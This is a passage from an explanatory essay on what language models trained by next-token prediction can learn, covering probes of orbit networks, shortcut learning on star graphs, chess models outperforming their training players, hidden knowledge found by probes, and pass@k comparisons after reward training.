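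Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and added noise to past positions so the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. Networks given 100 past positions encoded the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) and the force less well ($R^2\approx0.9$). This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

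A network that could see only two positions encoded the force almost exactly ($R^2\approx0.999$). With so little to go on, the simplest method is to extend the line through the two points and bend it by the pull of gravity:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\mathbf r_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration, which the network has to work out. The sun had the same mass in all these simulations, so the acceleration depended on position alone, which made the task easier than the original one.

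The networks with 100 positions made smaller prediction errors than the one with two, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. The loss therefore favoured Kepler's description. Newton's law also applies to rockets and falling apples, but nothing in these data rewarded a network for that generality. Even in this simple case, two different accounts of the world can predict almost the same data.

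In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training on forces damaged the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues wanted to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and fitted a linear readout to its activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the readout's force estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.05 after full retraining, and 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw positions. Retraining had weakened the network's record of speed and distance, which Internò and colleagues attribute to narrow data in which every star had the same mass.

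In a supernova simulation, retraining produced the opposite error, an overestimate of what the networks had already learned. A linear readout could recover almost nothing about the explosion's energy from networks that predicted the explosion poorly. After full retraining, their energy estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, apparently because the networks learned about the energy during retraining.

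This is good evidence that the orbit network held information about force, but weaker evidence that it had learned Newton's law. The readout's estimates were still off by about a quarter on average, and people who already knew the law had to supply the force values used to fit the readout. A physicist who understands gravity can apply the law to a new problem without anyone else having to extract it first.

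### A path with a hidden first step

In the orbit experiments, the loss didn't favour Newton's law. Training can also fail to produce an inference that the loss rewards. One cause is teacher forcing, which always gives the network the correct earlier tokens.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether teacher forcing produces an accurate next-token predictor. They distinguish this question from LeCun's argument that models drift when they continue their own text. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, it has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Such a model could still be an excellent predictor, and a program that checks the model's output and backtracks might correct its errors.

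They test this with paths through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms extend from a centre. Here is a small example with centre 4 and three arms:

- 4 → 7 → 2 → 9
- 4 → 1 → 8 → 5
- 4 → 3 → 6 → 0

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, then gives 4 as the start and 5 as the goal. The correct answer is 4, 1, 8, 5, which is easy to find by tracing the connections back from 5 to the centre.

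During training, however, the network sees each correct step before it has to predict the next one:

| Next token | Answer so far | Easiest way to predict it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Guess among 7, 1 and 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 8 | 4, 1 | Find the connection that leads out of 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 1, 8 | Find the connection that leads out of 8 | 0 |

The network learns to follow whichever arm it is already on, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer.

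Choosing the right arm would still lower the loss by 1.58 bits per problem, so the loss does reward planning. But once the shortcut has reduced the loss on the later tokens to zero, those tokens no longer help the network learn how to trace a path, and it has to learn the entire method from the loss on the first step. Partial progress may not lower that loss, because tracing back only one connection, from 5 to 8, doesn't identify which neighbour of the centre comes first.

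Both a transformer and Mamba, a newer design that works differently, failed completely on new graphs of the same kind as their training examples. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same failure on star-shaped graphs of several sizes, with accuracy no better than chance. According to the paper, the network memorises the first steps of the training examples. Given a new graph, it follows a random arm to the end, which would be right a third of the time in the small example.

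Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct answer in the training input with meaningless placeholders, so that the network has to predict every step from the graph alone. In the small example, the last step is the goal, the step before it is one connection back, and the step before that is two connections back. This training probably helps because the network can learn to trace the path back from the goal one connection at a time. With the same kinds of networks and graphs as before, the method solved the task in some settings.

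### Changing the graph or the training

Later studies show that the failure depends heavily on details such as the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several objectives on star graphs with up to five arms of length five. On the largest graphs, even networks trained to predict four extra tokens failed, while a network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test problem.

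The amount of training data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that Bachmann and Nagarajan reused a fixed set of 200,000 examples, while some later researchers generated new graphs for every batch. Rival methods did better with new graphs, presumably because networks can't lower the loss by memorising first steps that never recur.

The best test of the explanation is to remove the shortcut. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) does this with a binary tree, in which the path so far doesn't determine the next step. Networks trained to predict only the next token then began to learn to plan, though predicting several tokens at once still worked better. The next-token objective therefore doesn't prevent planning, but it can fail to teach it when the text offers an easier way to predict most of the tokens.

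Writing from left to right is also part of the problem. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) notes that it requires a model to trace the whole arm before producing the first step. Discrete diffusion models can fill in an answer in other orders, so they can begin near the goal, where each step back is easy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that the same weakness affects harder tasks, such as writing stories, where an early scene may have to prepare for a later one. But ordinary prose usually contains more clues about what comes later than a star graph does. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that researchers could predict tokens two or three places ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. This doesn't prove that the model plans, although the survey treats it as proof,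 because the next three words of a common phrase may be easy to guess without any plan.

### What one forward pass can compute

A network that has learned the right method may still not have enough layers to carry it out. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves a general limit on what transformers can compute. If a transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute something in a single pass, so can a circuit with a fixed number of layers. Each element of the circuit switches on when enough of its inputs are on. For longer inputs, the circuit can have more elements in each layer, but not more layers.

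These circuits can add, multiply and sort, but most computer scientists believe they can't solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve quickly. Suppose someone lines up five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. If a standard conjecture is correct, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the cups' final order for lists of every length.

The theorem still allows a network to handle many lists of practical length. The network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. Other problems, such as working out the state of an arbitrary computer program after many steps, have no known shortcut like this. The theorem also covers only what a network could do with the best possible weights, and the star graph results show that training may not find those weights.

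Writing down intermediate steps lifts much of the limit. The model can write the new order of the cups after each swap, and the next forward passes only have to apply one more swap to it. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), where the number of written steps makes all the difference:

| Written steps, as the input gets longer | What a transformer can do |
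|---|---|
| None | At most what circuits with a fixed number of layers can do |
| Growing with the logarithm of the input's length | Only slightly more |
| Growing in proportion to the length | Track the cups through lists of any length |
| Growing as any fixed power of the length | Solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. No known factoring method for ordinary computers is that fast, so written steps don't solve the problem of Yudkowsky's longest primes. They can help a lot with easier problems. On Rule 54, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows overtook those that predicted the result directly.

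The network must still be able to learn the steps. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models to find the shortest path through a graph, writing out their working before the answer. The efficient method recorded the shortest distance to each point, which avoids checking an exponential number of routes. The inefficient method explored routes and backtracked. The models learned the inefficient method more readily and predicted its tokens with more confidence. Next-token training can therefore favour a long method with predictable steps over a short one with harder steps.

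### Answers without written steps

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, measured how well models do mathematics when they have to answer immediately. In December 2025, he estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling roughly every nine months. A model estimated the human times, so the figures are approximate.

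A few minutes of human work is a lot to fit into a single pass, which shows that a short answer can require substantial computation. Post-training may account for part of the ability, though. Human time is also a poor measure of how many dependent steps a problem needs, since a network may immediately recall a fact or do a multiplication that would take a person most of those minutes.

Some newer systems take extra steps without writing them out, by feeding a network's activations back into it. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that a low next-token loss doesn't guarantee that these hidden steps stay accurate. A network can predict the next token perfectly while its activations contain errors that don't affect that token. If it feeds those activations back in repeatedly, the errors can accumulate. In one of Hong's examples, each step keeps 90%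 of the old error and adds new random error, so the average squared error grows from 1 after one step to 4.3 after eight and 5.1 after sixteen. Developers who want long chains of hidden steps therefore have to test those chains directly.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer uses only results from the layer below, at the current position or earlier ones. A 100-layer network therefore can't chain together more than 100 layers of computation, however long the text, unless it writes an intermediate result as a token and reads it back. It can't do this while predicting someone else's text, because the writer has already chosen the tokens. The writer of Yudkowsky's rap battle could try a rhyme, reject it and start again, but the predictor can't write down drafts of its own.

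This limits how far the hidden inference can surpass the writer's own. A network can do a great deal of work in parallel, such as comparing many possible writers or combining evidence from thousands of papers. It is much less likely to work through a long original proof in a single pass, because each step depends on earlier ones. To find such a proof, it would probably have to write out much of the reasoning.

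## How far sampled text can exceed the best writer in the data

Chess makes it easy to test whether a model can outperform the people it imitates, because ratings put players and programs on the same scale. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks only on the games of weak players and measured how well the networks played. They also worked out the conditions under which a model can outperform its sources.

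They call a source of training examples an expert, however bad it is, so a beginner at chess counts as one. Suppose experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$ answer questions, a reward gives each answer a score, and $R(f)$ is the average score of $f$ on a test. A model $\hat f$ trained on their answers achieves transcendence if

$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

To transcend its training data, a model only has to outperform the best individual whose work is in that data. A network that outplays every beginner in its data has done this, even if any club player would beat it.

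### A perfect imitator is an average

Zhang and colleagues first consider an ideal learner with unlimited data, where each training question goes to an expert picked at random. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x)$$

Sampling from this average has the same effect as picking an expert at random and answering as that expert would. The model's expected score is therefore the mean of the experts' scores, and a mean can't exceed the largest number in it:

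$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

If three experts find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, a model trained on their moves finds it 40% of the time. This is an example of Proposition 1 of *Transcendence*, which assumes that the model samples at temperature 1 and that every expert is equally likely to have answered any question. A model can outperform the best expert if either assumption fails.

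### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose a position has seven legal moves. Each expert picks the best one 40% of the time and each of the six others 10% of the time. A perfect imitator has the same probabilities, so plain sampling is right 40% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+6\times 0.1^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.22}\approx 0.73$$

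As the temperature approaches zero, the model's probability of choosing the best move approaches 1, although no player in the data chooses it even half the time. Sampling at low temperature is like collecting many answers to the same question and giving the most common one.

How well this works depends on how the experts go wrong. In each row below, they find the best move 40% of the time:

| Where the other 60% goes | Right at temperature 1 | Right at 0.5 | Right near zero |
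|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to each of six wrong moves | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| 35% to one wrong move, 5% to each of five others | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| 60% to one wrong move | 40% | 31% | 0% |

If all the experts favour the same error, as in the last row, adding more of them doesn't help.

A model trained on several experts can choose the right answer even when it is no expert's favourite. Suppose one expert plays the best move 40% of the time, a first blunder 55% and a second blunder 5%, while another expert has the two blunder rates reversed. Their average gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%. At a temperature near zero, a copy of either expert would always blunder, but the model trained on both would always play the best move. Zhang and colleagues' term "majority vote" is therefore a little loose, because the best move would get no votes if each expert voted only for their favourite.

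In general, sampling at every temperature below some threshold beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the model's most probable answer does (Proposition 2). The formula in *Transcendence* would give 23% instead of 73% in the first example, because it divides the probabilities by the temperature, whereas ordinary software divides the raw scores. The proofs work for either version because both choose the most probable answer as the temperature approaches zero.

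Propositions 3 and 4 cover two special cases. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. A model trained on this expert can do better by leaving out the random answers. In Proposition 4, each expert is always right in one area and guesses everywhere else. With five experts, equal areas and seven possible answers, each expert is right on a fifth of the questions and on a seventh of the rest, or 31% in total. A model trained on all five gives the right answer a probability of 31% and each wrong one 11%, so at low temperature it answers every question correctly.

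### Chess networks trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained networks with 50 million weights on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks read the record of each game character by character. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

The researchers measured the strength of three levels of the chess program Stockfish on the Lichess scale, then had each network play 100 games against each level. A network lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

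At temperature 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though another passage of the paper gives a rating closer to 1450 for the first network. Even at 1450, that network would be 450 points above the best player in its data and, under the usual rating formula, would be expected to score about 93% against that player. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the top rating in its data.

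To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the network trained on the weakest players' games had played at temperature 0.001. At each turn, they compared its move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and by more than five points in some positions. They matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, compared with 23% for moves sampled at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network gained mainly by doing much better in a small number of positions.

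Some of the errors that low temperature removes are probably the network's own. Lichess doesn't allow illegal moves, but an imperfect network sometimes gives them a little probability, and sampling at temperature 1 will occasionally pick one. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain over temperature 1 came from averaging out human mistakes, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the human ratings.

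### Why the third network failed

Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its data were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random slips. They sampled a million games from each set and looked at positions that had come up more than 100 times, about 3,000 positions per set. Moves in these positions varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500.

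This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. There were only three sets of games, and they differed in skill as well as diversity. Stronger players may agree more because they find the good move more often, which would not harm a vote. Positions that recur 100 times also come mostly from openings and endgames, while many games are decided by blunders in the middlegame.

Another possibility is that a network of this size cannot play above a rating of 1500. Matches reported by Badanin (2026) in *CHSM8* count against this. His own chess network, which has 210 million weights, played two networks with about 50 million weights each. It scored 89% against the one trained on players rated up to 1500, but only 72% against the one whose training games had no rating limit. So a network of the smaller size can play considerably better when it learns from better games.

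Zhang and colleagues also had language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models scored higher at low temperature. This shows that low temperature helps, but not that the models surpassed anyone, because there are no scores for the people who wrote the training text. In a simpler simulation with known experts, a model beat the best of five noisy labellers when the labellers disagreed enough and the temperature was low.

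They write that they have no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning, but just denoising of errors". The mathematics supports their caution, because the vote can only return the answer that is already most common in the model's predictions.

### What a vote can't fix

Badanin found the same limit in ordinary language. He needed 30 million written descriptions of playing style, each covering one player's side of a chess game, so he had a large language model write three million of them and trained a small one on the results. A program then checked for claims that the game record contradicted, such as a sacrifice in a game that had none. The large model's descriptions failed this check 4.7% of the time.

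The small model always chose its most probable token. On style, it agreed with the large model slightly better than a second sample from the large model did, which Badanin attributes to the lack of sampling noise. But it failed the check 4.5% of the time, so it had also copied the large model's false claims. Other small models, trained partly on descriptions by a model that often invented sacrifices, learned to invent them too.

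Badanin then removed every set of descriptions that contained a false claim, about a fifth of the data, and retrained the small model. Its failure rate fell to 0.5%, far below that of the model it had learned from. The small model surpassed its teacher on the teacher's systematic errors only because a program had checked the descriptions against the games. The program checked five kinds of claim, so other errors could have remained in the data.

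A vote also discards good answers that are rare. If one player in a hundred finds a winning sacrifice and the rest choose between two quiet moves, a model at low temperature will never play the sacrifice, so in that position it is worse than the best player in its data. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) objects that training chess models on pooled games suppresses rare but effective strategies.

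Researchers trained separate copies of a chess network, each on the games of one of ten grandmasters. They then combined the five strongest copies using a router, a learned component that selects which two have the most influence as the game develops. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the combination scored about 69% of the points, compared with 66% for the best single copy and 54% for the original network. It also beat a network trained on all the grandmasters' games together, and combinations whose parts had trained on random shares of those games. Dividing the same games by player therefore helped.

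None of this is transcendence, because real grandmasters would win almost every game against that opponent. The copies lost between 13% and 22% of their games through illegal moves. Badanin found that close imitation of a great player can also make a network weaker. Of his 14 networks fine-tuned on individual players, the one trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games improved most at predicting its player's moves, but its rating against Stockfish fell from 1890 to 1850. A player's moves often depend on calculation, and a network that copies the moves may not be able to follow them up.

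### Writers who stick to what they know

Proposition 1 assumes that all experts answer every kind of question equally often. Real writers write more about subjects they know, so most text about cryptography, for example, comes from people who know some cryptography. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the advantage a model gains from this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which is the vote among experts, and from skill generalisation, where a model answers a question that none of its experts could answer.

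Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each give the right answer 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both fields, a perfect imitator also scores 60%. But if the specialist writes 80% of the text in each field, the imitator is right with probability

$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.3=0.78$$

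The model beats both writers at temperature 1, without needing a vote, because it has learned to answer legal questions mostly as the lawyer would.

Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be the expected score of $a$ on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ the probability that text about $x$ comes from $a$. A perfect imitator can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

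This means each expert has to write more on the questions where that expert does better. That isn't enough to guarantee that the imitator beats the better expert. If $a$ is right 90% of the time in both fields, $b$ is right 30% of the time in both, and $a$ writes 80% of everything, the expression is positive, but the imitator scores 78%, below $a$'s 90%.

### An invented world of facts

Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes using a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who governs a place or where someone died. They took its structure from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. The graph had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the entities. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs,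 then had them complete sentences about the facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

The number of experts matters because the vote works only if someone knows the answer and the false beliefs are spread out. With five experts who each know 20% of the facts, about a third of the facts are unknown to all of them ($0.8^5\approx 0.33$), and a fact that only one expert knows gets one vote, the same as each false belief. With 100 experts, about 20 vote for the truth while the other 80 split their votes among different false beliefs.

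For the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how strongly the experts favored clusters they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the graph. Accuracy rose as experts wrote less about what they didn't know. If the experts' false beliefs were as random as in the denoising test, the vote would also explain part of this result.

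These two tests are encouraging about facts that many people record independently, or that mostly specialists write about. They are weaker evidence about popular myths, because people who share a misconception may write about it far more often than the few who know better.

### Putting together facts that no one expert knows

The generalisation test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, the model had to say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model's training data included such two-step questions only where one expert knew both facts.

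Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on up to 80,000 examples of two-step questions. It learned the single facts almost perfectly and scored 34% on two-step questions that crossed between experts. Always naming the most common suitable answer would have scored about 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised it to 37%, but rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

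The model's accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate answer first. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because each step then requires something an expert has written.

They argue that a learner biased toward simple solutions should combine facts once memorising the answers would take more space. Memorising 80,000 two-step answers takes 80,000 entries, while a learner that does two single-fact lookups needs at most 54,500, plus a fixed amount of space for chaining them. Unless that overhead is large, the learner should have combined facts on every question. The 34% suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably find the simpler solution, much as it failed to find the backward trace on the star graphs.

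*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests how well a language model combines skills it learned separately. After a skill had trained alongside a partner skill, the pair worked at a median of 95% or better. With newly trained versions of the same partners, the medians fell to 13% or less, and the skill didn't generally work with partners it had never trained alongside. One exception was reversing, which also worked with addition without having trained alongside it. These skills were add-ons to a finished model, so the result may not apply to skills that a network learns together from ordinary text.

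The variety of skill combinations in the data seems to matter more than the number of examples. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that seeing more distinct combinations helped image generators more than seeing more images. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) suggests that developers can generate examples of combinations that ordinary text rarely contains. If that works, though, the new combinations are in the training data, so a model that produces them isn't going beyond it.

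*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tested networks on a chess situation absent from their training data. It trained them on games in which nobody ever gave check, then asked for replies to a check. A network with 9.7 million weights put 45% of its probability on legal replies, and one with 163 million weights put 52% there. A network of the smaller size trained on ordinary games reached 85%. General improvement made up for some of the missing training data, but the network 17 times larger still did far worse than the small one trained on games with checks.

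Reward training may not remove the difficulty either. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that needed a skill the model hadn't practised. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", where a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. So there is good evidence that a model's text can surpass its writers by removing scattered errors and gathering specialists' knowledge, modest evidence that it can do so by combining that knowledge, and very little that it can do so by inventing something new.

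### Predicting an opponent instead of copying a player

A program can also use a predictor without copying anyone's decisions. In rock paper scissors, suppose the recorded players choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A program that imitates them breaks even against them. A program that predicts their moves and plays the best reply will always choose paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. It plays better than anyone in the data, although it learned only from their play and the scoring rules.

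Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, measure how reliable such a player is by its regret, which is how much worse it did than if it had repeated the best single action throughout. If the model has learned the opponents' behaviour perfectly and they keep behaving that way, the best reply has an expected regret of zero or less. A strong player of most games does much better than repeating one action, so this result doesn't show that a predictor would match the best player.

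The guarantee disappears when the opponent adapts. A program that always plays paper loses every round to someone who notices and switches to scissors. Mohri and colleagues prove that, for any predictor, there is some game and some sequence of opposing moves for which a player who always chooses the best reply has high regret. Adding a little randomness to the replies can help, but only with a suitable predictor. When the game is to guess the next token, this randomised reply is the same as sampling from the model at low temperature.

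They also show how to repair a predictor that can use the whole history of the game. The repaired version makes the original predictions until its regret grows suspiciously large, then switches to predictions based on how often the opponent has made each move. It almost never switches against the opponents it trained on, so its prediction loss on ordinary training data would barely differ from the original's. Yet an adaptive opponent could exploit the original and not the repaired version. Prediction loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will play against someone trying to beat it.

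The repair can fail for a predictor whose input is limited to recent moves. Mohri and colleagues construct a case in which the input covers half the length of the game and no predictor with the same limit can both stay close to the original and avoid high regret. Extending the repaired predictor's input further back solves the problem, and its guarantee improves with each extra move.

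## What a model knows but does not say, and what further training adds

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often, so it doesn't help when the model assigns the right answer a very low probability. But a network's activations sometimes favour a right answer that almost never appears in its output.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models know more facts than they express. A single reply is a poor measure of knowledge, because it depends on the wording of the question and on how the software picks tokens. They therefore collected many possible answers to each question and defined knowledge as the ability to rank the right ones above the wrong ones. If $A$ is the set of right answers, $B$ is a set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ gives each answer a score, the model's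 knowledge is

$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb{1}[S(a)>S(b)]$$

The last term is 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K$ is the share of pairs ordered correctly. Random scores would order about half of them correctly.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external score does.

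Gekhman and colleagues studied post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

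One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
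| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer is higher for the right answer in three pairs, the probability of "True" is higher in five, and the probe's score is higher in all eight. This comparison uses only the order of the scores. The probe gives the correct answer "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, so it would have rejected that answer if it had been used to classify answers as right or wrong.

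The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be a rise in $K$ from 0.5 to 0.7, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability the model gave to "True", which suggests that models can recognise some answers they would rarely generate.

The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers tried only three external scores and a better one might exist. The probe also learned from labelled examples, while the models judged their own answers without any. Still, training a probe is close to the test nostalgebraist proposed for telling a hidden ability from a missing one.

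### Answers that never came up in a thousand tries

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. The figure was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only the cases where the model's probability of generating the right answer was below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these right answers probably had a lower probability than that.

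The probe's training examples make this result more convincing, because the right answer in them was always the one the model had chosen. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked these rare ones low. But a right answer can rank high without the model knowing the fact, for instance if it is the only name on the list from the right country.

Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answers missing from the samples would have raised it to 32.0%.

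The chess network gives a good move a low probability because a weak player would miss it, but imitation doesn't seem to explain why Gemma confused buses with engines. Gekhman and colleagues compare such failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A model can therefore fail to output information stored in its network even when the prompt simply asks for the right answer.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

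A team at Anthropic looked for internal contents that a model could easily express, whether or not it does. *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) introduces the work for general readers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the details.

The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers that the network holds at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, a small change to it will alter the final layer at that position and at later ones. The lens averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

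$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the network's usual last step gives a score for every token. Averaging over many prompts matters because an activation might raise a word's probability in one text for reasons specific to that text.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it wrote out the numbers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its raw sequence.

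These reportable contents are a small part of what the network represents, and only a few are strongly active at a time. They form a coherent picture only in the middle layers. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network and mainly the next token in the last few layers. When the researchers suppressed the reportable contents, the model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many routine inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. The researchers compare this to a theory of the human brain in which a small shared workspace makes information available for speech and deliberate thought, though they take no position on whether models have experiences.

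So the model needs the reportable contents for some kinds of reasoning. Much of the other processing is routine. The paper gives the length of a line of text as an example of low-level bookkeeping, and Claude presumably uses its count of characters without being able to report it. However, the lens is only approximate, and its basic form covers only concepts with a single-token name, so it could miss reasoning that no short word describes.

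The information that both studies found inside the models was ordinary. Every spouse and record label was already in a database, and Gekhman and colleagues needed those records to train and test their probe. Any reader could have noticed that a count to five was halfway done. Hardly anyone could recognise a protein from its sequence by eye, but public databases list many sequences with their functions, and the model may have learned the answer there. These findings are good evidence that a network can contain information that its output doesn't show, but they provide no evidence that it has a hidden ability to reason better than people.

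Searching for such a reasoner requires problems that the model can't solve with ordinary prompting but whose answers a program can check. Developers also use checkable problems in post-training, when they reward a model for correct answers. The model's ability came from learning to predict text if the rewards only make it produce solutions it could already find, and at least partly from the rewards if they enable it to find new ones.

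### One success in many attempts

Researchers usually study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In an invented test with two problems, a base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. Reward training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average over the two problems then depends on the number of attempts:

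| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is better for getting a single answer, but the base model is better with a reliable checker and plenty of attempts, because it can solve both problems.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reward training on mathematics. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version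 when each had 128 attempts.

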